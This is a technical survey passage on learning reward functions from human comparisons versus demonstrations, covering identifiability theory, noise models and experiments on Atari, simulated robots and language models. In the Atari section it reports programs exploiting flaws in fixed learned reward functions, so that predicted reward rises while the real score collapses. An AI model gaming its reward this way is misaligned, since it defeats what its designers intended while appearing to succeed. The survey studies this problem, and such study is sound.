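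A third group of papers treats preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning as separate problems. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists learning from demonstrations, goals and preferences as parallel approaches. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) says that both problems involve modelling an expert's reward, but from significantly different data. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls some preference-based methods an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning, but also uses the name "preference-based (inverse) reinforcement learning".

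These classifications differ mainly in how they define inverse reinforcement learning. If it means inferring a reward function from any evidence about what a person wants, it includes learning from comparisons. If the evidence must be demonstrations, preference learning generalises it only if demonstrations can be reduced to comparisons. T-REX fits either definition badly, because it learns from demonstrations, but their ranking adds information that the demonstrations alone do not contain.

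### Verdict on the three claims

Demonstrations can be rewritten as pairwise comparisons, with the demonstrated behaviour preferred to each alternative, if the demonstrator makes no errors and the learner compares policies when chance matters. This follows from the definition of optimal behaviour, so the rewriting adds no evidence and makes no assumption about the choice set safer. The claim does not hold for Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories. When the demonstrator errs, the likelihood is that of a choice from the whole set, not a series of pairs, and the options may be actions scored by Q* instead of trajectories.

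The expressiveness premise holds for a consistent demonstrator in a fixed environment, where preference learning has a practical advantage over inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage shrinks if the demonstrator's mistakes follow a known pattern or if she demonstrates under changing conditions.

The common form, which treats data as choices among options, has the widest scope, but it needs one amendment. Brown and colleagues object that a single choice cannot encode a ranking or a dislike, so the form must allow a series of choices. The Plackett–Luce model already builds rankings this way, and a failed demonstration can be represented as one that loses to each of several others. The amended form covers every kind of data discussed here except Kim and colleagues' bounds, which specify the size of a difference. But it settles little by itself, because the designer still has to decide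 what the options were, what each one stands for and how people err when choosing among them.

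## How much comparisons and demonstrations reveal about the reward

Comparisons can answer questions that a perfect demonstration leaves open, such as which of two poor routes is better, but they may not contain all the information a demonstration does. One way to check is to work out, for each kind of data, which reward functions a learner could not tell apart even with an unlimited amount. If several remain, the reward is only partially identifiable from that data.

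### Sorting reward functions into groups

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function f. Its input is the true reward function R, and its output f(R) is everything the learner would observe with unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the data cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂. The source therefore sorts all reward functions into groups, and the learner can find the right group but not the right member of it. A source f is at least as informative as a source g if, for all R₁ and R₂,

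f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This means every group of f lies inside a group of g. Two sources are incomparable if each separates some reward functions that the other does not.

For the delivery robot with w₂ = −1, each value of w₁ is a different reward function. If the owner always drives her best route, her choice separates these values into three groups, ignoring ties. She drives C if w₁ is below 0, A if it is between 0 and 2, and D if it is above 2. Her exact ranking of the four routes also splits the middle group at w₁ = 1, where the order of B, C and D reverses. If her answers to comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, their probabilities distinguish every value of w₁, because she chooses A over C with probability σ(w₁).

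An application, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward, so it too groups reward functions by the result they give. Ambiguity in the data does no harm if all the reward functions that the data can't distinguish give the same result in the application. A robot that will only choose among the four routes needs only the three groups that the best route provides.

### Changes to the reward that data can miss

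The best-known change of this kind is potential shaping. It replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ gives a number to each state and is zero wherever a trajectory ends. Suppose the robot can drive from the hall to the customer's door directly or through the kitchen, and γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
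|---|---|---|
| Hall to door | 5 | 5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Kitchen to door | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

The return of the kitchen route is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 under the original reward and 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = 5.5 under the shaped one. Shaping adds nine points when the robot enters the kitchen and subtracts ten a step later, which discounting reduces to nine. In general, shaping changes the return of an n-step clip by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). For a complete trajectory, the change is −Φ(s₀), so all trajectories from the same starting state shift by the same amount and the optimal policy stays the same. But the return of a clip that stops in the kitchen rises from 1 to 10.

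S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The lift in the earlier example takes one minute nine times out of ten and 20 minutes when it sticks. If each minute costs a point, the rewards are −1 and −20, with an average of −2.9. Rewards of −3 for a working lift and −2 for a stuck one have the same average. A robot that maximises average return will behave identically under both reward functions, although the second makes getting stuck the better result.

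Masking changes the rewards of transitions that never appear in the data. Some are impossible, such as driving through a wall, and others are unreachable because no trajectory from a starting state leads to them. If the robot cannot get onto the roof, its owner's views about driving there affect neither its behaviour nor any comparison of its complete trips.

### What each kind of data determines

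Skalse and colleagues prove which changes to the reward function leave each kind of data the same. They assume unlimited data from a known environment and people who judge trajectories by their returns. A lottery here is a probability distribution over complete trajectories, and a person prefers the lottery with the higher average return.

| Data source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Rewards of impossible transitions |
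| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Preferences between lotteries | The same, and the scale of the reward |
| Exact order of complete trajectories | At least what lotteries leave open, and more in some environments |
| Exact order of clips | Rewards of impossible transitions and the scale, and more in some environments |
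| Boltzmann-rational policy | All potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Optimal policy | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward almost completely, because one can compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If people choose the step with probability p, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)),

where β describes how reliably people choose. At β = 1, a step that people choose 73.1% of the time has a reward of 1. The result depends on having clips of different lengths, because equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step.

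The same formula gives the difference in return between any two complete trajectories. No trajectory has a return fixed at zero, so the returns are determined only up to a common constant. Two reward functions whose returns agree up to a constant can still differ on individual steps, but Skalse and colleagues show that they can differ only by potential shaping. If two trajectories share their steps up to a state s, any difference between the two reward functions' returns from s onward must be the same for both trajectories. This difference can therefore depend only on s, and it serves as the potential.

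A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Comparing how often she takes an action with how often she takes the best one gives the action's optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). If an owner takes route A 64.4% of the time and D 23.7% of the time, the advantage of D is log(0.237/0.644) = −1. In a longer task, the advantage combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Her behaviour does not show how much comes from each, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping. The maximum-entropy policy based on Q_soft leaves the same ambiguity.

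An optimal policy reveals the least, since it shows only which actions are best. A reward R′ fits if there is a function Ψ for which

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under the true reward. Ψ is then the optimal state value under R′. This result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so that an action she never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, the learner also has to allow for a reward of zero everywhere.

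### Why errors help

The owner's mistakes make her comparisons more informative. An owner who never errs ranks the items A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C at both w₁ = 1.2 and w₁ = 1.5, so her answers to the six comparisons can't distinguish the two values. An owner who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses A over D with probability σ(2 − w₁), which is 69% at w₁ = 1.2 and 62% at w₁ = 1.5. The learner can therefore estimate the difference in reward between A and D from how often she errs. With enough repeated comparisons, it can also recover the exact order, because she chooses the better item in each pair more than half the time.

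Exact answers can also reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the environment allows rewards to add up. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, so the exact order of clips contains a tie that fixes the ratio of the rewards. In another of their examples, only one transition earns a reward, so any positive value for it produces the same order.

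### When the exact order is not enough

Suppose the robot can either take route D for certain or take a gamble that leads to A or C with equal probability. It might face this choice if it has to set off before knowing whether a parcel will be ready.

| | w₁ = 1.2 | w₁ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the routes | A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C | A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C |
| Return of D | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average return of the gamble | 0.6 | 0.75 |
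| Better choice | Gamble | D |

The order of the routes stays the same, but the best policy changes at w₁ = 4/3. The learner therefore cannot tell what the robot should do, even though the owner never errs and has compared every pair of routes. The earlier examples of this problem used freely chosen rewards, but it also occurs here, where the reward is linear in known features.

Asking the owner to compare D with the gamble would solve the problem. If the gamble gives A with probability q and C otherwise, she finds it as good as D when q × w₁ = 2w₁ − 2. Indifference at q = 2/3 means that w₁ = 1.5, and indifference at q = 1/3 means that w₁ = 1.2. This is the classical method of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and it measures rewards without relying on mistakes. It assumes that she cares only about the average return, not about risk itself. A longer route could replace the gamble. The earlier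 route with four parcels and four metres of carpet beats A when w₁ exceeds 4/3, which is also when D beats the gamble with q = 1/2, so comparing that route with A settles the choice between D and that gamble.

A similar difficulty arises for language models, where chance determines which prompt comes next. One model may write better poems while another gives better medical advice, so knowing which response is better for each prompt does not show which model is better overall. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always choose the most preferred model from such data, however much of it there is. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model still trade off one model's strengths against another's, but if the comparisons contain no information about how much better one response is than another, those trade-offs come from Bradley–Terry's assumptions.

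These results limit the claim that comparisons contain all the information in demonstrations. If the owner faces the gamble and chooses D, a learner that assumes she acts optimally learns that w₁ is at least 4/3. No number of exact comparisons among the four routes would have shown this. The comparisons do show that she prefers A to D, which her choice of D over the gamble does not. When chance matters, exact comparisons of trajectories and optimal demonstrations can therefore each reveal something about the reward that the other does not.

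Comparisons reveal everything about the reward that demonstrations do in three cases. In a deterministic environment, exact comparisons of trajectories reveal the optimal behaviour, because the best trajectory ranks first. When outcomes depend on chance, comparisons of lotteries over trajectories are enough, because each policy is such a lottery. If the learner knows how people err, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine everything that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals from the same starting states.

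In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, that last relationship also holds in reverse. With only one starting state, every potential has the same value in all starting states, and because transitions are deterministic, redistribution affects only impossible ones. Noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of complete trajectories therefore leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward, so comparisons lose their greater expressiveness, at least with unlimited data and a known pattern of errors.

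### Combining sources

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources are incomparable, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone. For example, the order of the four routes restricts w₁ to values between 1 and 2, and the owner's choice of D over the gamble raises the lower limit to 4/3. However, most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they expect collecting data in several environments to help more than combining sources in one.

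Another demonstrator in the same environment can help narrow down the reward if she visits state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators did not. The method of Kim and colleagues uses a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return. Under this method, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. The set is certain to shrink if her limit is below α/m, where α is the share of her time she spends on new state–action pairs and m is the number of pairs already covered. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and she spends 10% of her time on others, her limit must be below 0.005 to guarantee this, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. This condition is strict, but the set may shrink even when it is not met.

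### Using the reward in a new environment

People often want a reward function because conditions will change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do, because the tax had varied little. Economists inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated alternative taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such a prediction requires a reward function that remains correct under the new tax.

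Rewards that fit the same demonstrations can fail this test. Suppose the stairs cost 4 points and the robot moves to a building where the lift sticks half the time. Under the true rewards of −1 and −20, the lift now averages −10.5 and the robot should take the stairs. Under the redistributed rewards of −3 and −2, it averages −2.5 and the robot takes the lift. Let x be the reward for a working lift and y the reward for a stuck one. The demonstrations in the old building require only that

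0.9x + 0.1y = −2.9,

and the average in the new building is 0.5x + 0.5y. One can choose x and y to satisfy the first equation and give the second expression any value at all. For an average of +100, they are about −28.6 and 228.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Their theorem applies to any data that depend on the reward only through a Q-function, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. It shows that the data do not rule out a bad reward, not that a learner will choose one. Favouring simple rewards may help the learner avoid a bad one, but the learned reward then depends on this bias as well as on the data.

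Letting the reward depend only on the state and the action removes S′-redistribution, but the learner would still prefer the lift to the stairs, because it would give the lift a reward of −2.9 in both buildings. The restriction makes the reward easier to identify by assuming that getting stuck does not matter in itself. A designer can instead add a state for being stuck, with its own reward, but the learner then needs data about that state.

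Comparisons reveal more than demonstrations here if the owner judges trips by their returns. When she compares a trip in a working lift with a trip in a stuck one, and both with the stairs, she gives the learner evidence about x and y separately. This benefit disappears if she judges by regret, the model that Knox and colleagues proved identifies the optimal policies. She then does not blame the robot for bad luck, so her answers depend only on the optimal advantage and leave the same ambiguity as a Boltzmann-rational policy, including S′-redistribution.

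### Demonstrations in several environments

When the reward depends only on the state and the action, two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same maximum-entropy behaviour if and only if

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

for some potential Φ, a result that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The average on the right depends on the transition probabilities, so a different environment leaves a different set of rewards open. The true reward has to lie in both sets.

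In the kitchen example, suppose someone locks the kitchen's other door, so that a trip into the kitchen ends there. Under the original reward, the kitchen is worth 1 and the direct route 5, and a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 1 chooses the direct route at odds of about 55 to 1. Under the shaped reward, the kitchen is worth 10 because the extra nine points are never subtracted, and she would choose the kitchen at odds of about 148 to 1. The two rewards were indistinguishable while the door was open, but one or two demonstrations with it locked would almost certainly be enough to tell them apart.

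*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities are enough for the learned reward to work under any others. With demonstrations from only one environment, the guarantee covers only small changes to that environment.

A learner that can choose the environment should therefore choose one where demonstrations will reveal what it does not yet know about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose an algorithm for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn until it has a usable estimate of the weights. It then calculates how strongly the best policy in each environment depends on the most uncertain weights, and collects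 the next demonstrations where this dependence is strongest. Demonstrations in a house without carpets, for instance, give no information about w₂, because no policy there depends on it.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the return lost in the worst of the available environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, their algorithm needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the comparison methods. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's randomness follows a known pattern. If the expert deviates from this pattern, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is.

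### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity with an anchor, an action in each state whose reward they already know. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the researcher knows what a new engine costs. Kang shows how an anchor a₀ with a reward of zero determines everything else:

1. The log of how often the expert takes each action, relative to a₀, gives the difference in Q_soft between the two actions.
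2. At the anchor, V_soft(s) = γE[V_soft(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s), where the average assumes that the agent takes a₀. This equation has exactly one solution for V_soft.
3. V_soft and the differences from step 1 give Q_soft for every action. Subtracting γE[V_soft(s′)] leaves the reward.

The demonstrations cannot reveal a mistake in the anchor. If replacing an engine also causes disruption the researcher has not counted, the inferred rewards still reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly but may fail when conditions change. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a least-squares rule to define one reward in each group as the target, and measures how quickly an estimate approaches it. This gives the learner a definite answer, though the target need not be the true reward.

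Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is meant to separate the reward from the potential without an anchor. It trains a classifier, whose score combines a reward term and a shaping term, to distinguish the expert's steps from the program's own. Kang proves that the reward term is correct up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches an exact equilibrium. The guarantee fails if any of these conditions is not met.

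Sometimes the exact reward is not needed. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another's policy. Observing a single pair of policies may not determine the responding player's reward, so the goal is to find a reward under which that player would respond in approximately the same way.

### How much depends on the noise model

Noisy comparisons rank so high in the table because the theorems assume a precise link between the size of a reward gap and the frequency of errors. An unknown β does little harm if it is constant. The log-odds of A ≻ D are then β(2 − w₁) and those of D ≻ B are β(w₁ − 1), so their ratio depends only on w₁. It is 1 at w₁ = 1.5 and 4 at w₁ = 1.2. Only the scale of the reward remains unknown, and it does not affect the optimal policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers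 choose routes and activities, describes the same ambiguity for demonstrations, where a larger reward and larger errors can produce identical behaviour.

The problem is worse if reliability varies from pair to pair. Suppose the owner chooses A over D 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. With β = 1, this implies w₁ = 1.5. But w₁ = 1.2 fits equally well if she was less attentive to this pair, with β = 0.625, or if β was still 1 and she had a bias of 0.3 towards D. Xing proves that for any proposed rewards and any levels of attention, some set of biases reproduces all the observed frequencies exactly. If there are no biases but attention still varies, the frequencies show which option in each pair has the higher reward, but not how much higher it is.

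Extra questions can restore some of this information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the spread of people's judgements vary from one language model response to another. Comparisons alone then cannot determine both the average reward and the spread, but both become identifiable if the data also show how likely each response is to exceed two fixed quality thresholds.

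Pairwise comparisons also cannot reveal whether a person's errors are correlated. For example, an owner who is upset about her carpet may undervalue routes B and D at the same time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves this limit for normally distributed errors and uses choices among three options instead. This is another limit on replacing demonstrations with pairs, since a demonstration is a choice from a large set.

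### Limited data

The theorems assume that the learner knows every choice probability exactly. In practice, it would need about 200 answers to the same question for the difference between 69% and 62% to reach two standard errors. Large reward gaps are much harder to measure. A trip in a working lift beats one in a stuck lift by 19 points, so at β = 1 the owner would choose the stuck lift about once in 180 million answers. The learner would have to compare both with trips of intermediate length and add up the gaps.

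*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model gives meaningful differences in score only between items linked by a chain of comparisons or by shared features. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, we can't tell from the data how a poem scores against a recipe.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in the weights of a linear reward falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This is the same rate as for comparisons, and the error measure again excludes directions about which the data contain no information. More demonstrations make the estimate of the identifiable part of the reward more precise but don't reduce uncertainty about the rest.

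Some errors remain even in the identifiable part of the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies comparisons in which the learner cannot see the full state and has to estimate it with an imperfect model of the environment. Its upper bound on the reward error has one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on the model's accuracy. If a robot's sensors often misclassify tiles as carpet, asking its owner more questions will not correct the features the learner uses to estimate the reward.

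## Experiments with comparisons, demonstrations and both

The theory predicts that a learner with comparisons should sometimes outperform its demonstrator, because comparisons can rank behaviour that no demonstrator would choose to show. It also predicts that a learner with both kinds of data should do better, or need less human time, than a learner with only one, because each can provide information about the reward that the other lacks. Most of the experiments use video games or simulated robots, where a known score stands in for the true reward. The learner never sees this score, but researchers use it to measure the learner's performance.

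### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks. Their method runs three processes at once. A policy acts in the environment and learns to maximise the current estimate of the reward. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network fits a reward function to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood adjusted for a 10% chance that an answer is random.

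On eight simulated robotics tasks, the learner came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 answers. With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, it did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is positive for any behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, which makes it easier to learn from. On seven Atari video games, the learner improved substantially in most games with 5,500 human answers, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards passing other cars, and the learner did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

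The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. They had neither a demonstration nor an obvious reward function to write down. They also had no score to measure success, so the evidence is a video, but a backflip is easy to recognise.

People have to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. Comparisons of clips from early in training give little information about the situations the program reaches once it plays better.

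### Atari games with both kinds of data

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations to this method. A professional game tester played three to nine rounds of each of nine games. The program first learned to imitate the tester, then improved by learning from comparisons of its own clips. In some runs, the researchers also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing each of the program's first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as preferred. The first 500 questions thus yielded 1,000 extra comparisons that no person had to judge.

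The table compares the tester's average score with the program's after 6,800 answers from a simulated judge. The last column includes the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
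| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that the program outperformed the demonstrator in two games, Pong and Enduro. By these averages, it also did so in Breakout, although results there varied widely between runs. In all three games, comparisons alone did at least as well as both sources together, so the improvement over the demonstrator came from the comparisons. In Enduro, the demonstrations held the program back because the tester played rather badly.

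Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. The first three require long sequences of correct moves before anything good happens. A program that explores at random never produces such a sequence, so the judge only sees pairs of equally useless clips. The theorems about what can be learned from each source do not cover this benefit, because they assume unlimited data about every trajectory.

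Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. The exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons made performance much worse unless they included the automatic ones.

The researchers also trained new programs on finished reward functions without collecting more human feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these programs learned to exploit flaws in the reward functions, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. During normal training, the judge sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can rate it lower.

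### Ranking poor demonstrations

T-REX, the method that fits a reward function to ranked demonstrations, needs no answers during training. It can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose the owner has driven routes B, D and F, where F is D with an extra metre of carpet, and ranks them D ≻ B ≻ F. With w₂ = −1, D ≻ B means that w₁ > 1. B ≻ F means that w₁ − 1 > 2w₁ − 3, so w₁ < 2. Every w₁ between 1 and 2 makes A the best route, although she never drove it or compared it with anything. If the learner had treated her best demonstration as optimal, it would have inferred that w₁ is at least 2 and kept driving D.

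In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. They trained a program on the true reward, saved a copy after every five training steps and recorded one trajectory from each copy. T-REX received only the worst 9 to 40 of these trajectories, depending on the robot and the condition. It learned from 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips, labelling the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor trajectory can contain a good stretch, but pairing clips turns a few ranked trajectories into a large data set.

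Across these robots and several Atari games, the resulting policy often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method still worked when the ranking contained considerable errors, and when the researchers assumed that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. In the robot experiments, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true score, so the results show what the method can achieve with an accurate ranking, but not whether people would supply one.

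D-REX dispenses with the ranking. In Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the procedure is:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Add noise to its actions at several levels, up to the point where it acts almost at random.
3. Record several trajectories at each noise level.
4. For any two trajectories from different levels, record the less noisy one as preferred.
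5. Fit a reward function to these comparisons as in T-REX, and use reinforcement learning to maximise it.

The learner assigns positive reward to features that become rarer as the noise increases and negative reward to those that become more common. It can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX outperformed standard imitation methods, and in some tasks it clearly outperformed the demonstrator.

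No person makes these comparisons, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks. A correct ranking can also mislead. Suppose the owner always drives route B, and a robot that moves at random stays near its base and delivers nothing, as on route C. The comparison B ≻ C is true, but parcel deliveries and driving on the carpet both become rarer as noise increases. The learner therefore cannot tell whether she accepts the driving on the carpet for the sake of the parcel or likes it.

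### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2022) use demonstrations to form a prior over reward functions, then choose comparison questions to narrow it down. They tested the method in simulation and in user studies with a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base.

Starting with a demonstration makes sense for the delivery robot. An error-free drive along route A shows that A is the owner's favourite and leaves open only how she ranks the other routes. Asking her to compare A with D would therefore teach the robot nothing new, while asking her to compare D with B would settle the whole ranking.

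A pipeline with two stages can also lose information. Jason Brown and colleagues, whose ranking of demonstrations above the program's own behaviour came up earlier, point out that a reward function trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons may forget what the demonstrations taught it. Their method, LEOPARD, trains on everything at once by expressing it in one form, a partial order:

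failed demonstrations ≺ the program's own trajectories ≺ successful demonstrations.

If somebody has ranked the demonstrations, the learner adds those rankings to the same order. It treats each explicit comparison as a separate order of two items, so that contradictory answers don't make the data inconsistent. It also penalises jumps in the reward between consecutive steps. After each round of training, the learner adds the program's new trajectories to the order and fits the reward function again.

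The researchers tested LEOPARD on two simulated running robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a moon landing and a grid with a cliff. They compared it with two methods that also learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. One, AILP, combines comparisons with adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the program's. The other, the usual pipeline, runs a deep version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then trains on comparisons. The table shows average final scores over 16 runs, using the best setting for each of the other two methods in each task.

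| Method, using both sources | Half Cheetah | Cliff | Moon landing | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Usual pipeline | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

LEOPARD outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on every task, though the cliff averages leave out runs with extreme losses. It is hard to say how much of this margin comes from the single ordering, because LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods cannot do, and trained its reward function until the loss levelled off, while the usual pipeline needs a fixed amount of training. The pipeline did much better on three of the tasks when it had twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons, scoring 849 on the cliff, −159 on the moon landing and 1,780 with Ant. Adding a second source of data can therefore worsen results if the method handles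 it badly.

The researchers also tested whether LEOPARD does better with both comparisons and demonstrations than with only one. They first found how many of each gave moderately good results alone, and then combined half of each amount.

| Data given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff | Moon landing | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Successful demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
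| Both | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

The numbers after ± are standard errors. The combination scored higher than successful demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on the other two, but none of the differences reaches two standard errors. It was clearly better than comparisons alone on the cliff and probably better with Ant. The paper states that the mixture of all three kinds of data did best on the cliff, but in its reported results the two kinds of demonstration without comparisons did best.

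Combining comparisons and demonstrations is therefore a hedge against one source failing, and does not outperform the better source. A designer seldom knows in advance that comparisons will fail on a task, as they did on the cliff, where using half the budget for demonstrations was enough to prevent the failure.

### Language models that learn from demonstrations alone

Developers usually train a language model on example responses first and on human comparisons afterwards. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use the example responses for both steps. They start from maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and the same policy formula as DPO with β = 1, so the probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)). Here π_ref is the model after ordinary training on the examples. To make a demonstrated response y more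 likely, the learner changes the reward in the direction

∇r(x, y) − E[∇r(x, y′)],

where y′ is a response from the current model. This raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of what the model now writes. Fitting the comparison y ≻ y′ with the Bradley–Terry likelihood pushes the reward in the same direction for each pair, though less strongly once the reward clearly favours the demonstration. Zeng and colleagues therefore record every demonstration as preferred to a fresh response from the model, train an ordinary reward model on these pairs, improve the language model with it and repeat.

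These comparisons shouldn't take the model beyond its demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator writes response y with probability p(y) and the model writes it with probability q(y). With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, the best fit is

r(y) = log(p(y) / q(y)) + a constant.

In the first round, q is π_ref, so the improved policy is proportional to π_ref × p/π_ref = p, which is the demonstrator's distribution. The reward measures resemblance to the demonstrator, and imitating the demonstrator perfectly maximises the objective.

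In one experiment consistent with this, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters wrote 10,000 summaries of online posts as demonstrations for a learner with one billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the learner's summaries to the demonstrator's 24% of the time after ordinary training on the examples and 33% after the new method. The demonstrator had itself been trained on human comparisons, so its summaries also gave the learner indirect information about people's preferences.

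In a second experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model learned from a collection of dialogues. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, rose from 55.9% to 69.8% after two rounds. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37% to 80%, but accuracy on safety fell from 62% to 49%, about the level of guessing. Pairs of a good answer and the model's own answer presumably contain little information about when to refuse. Explicit comparisons could fill this gap, because a designer can choose pairs that differ in this respect.

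### Comparisons for meanings, demonstrations for weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons and demonstrations for different purposes in learning what a person's values are and how she weighs them. In their example, a driver chooses between a city route and a motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower.

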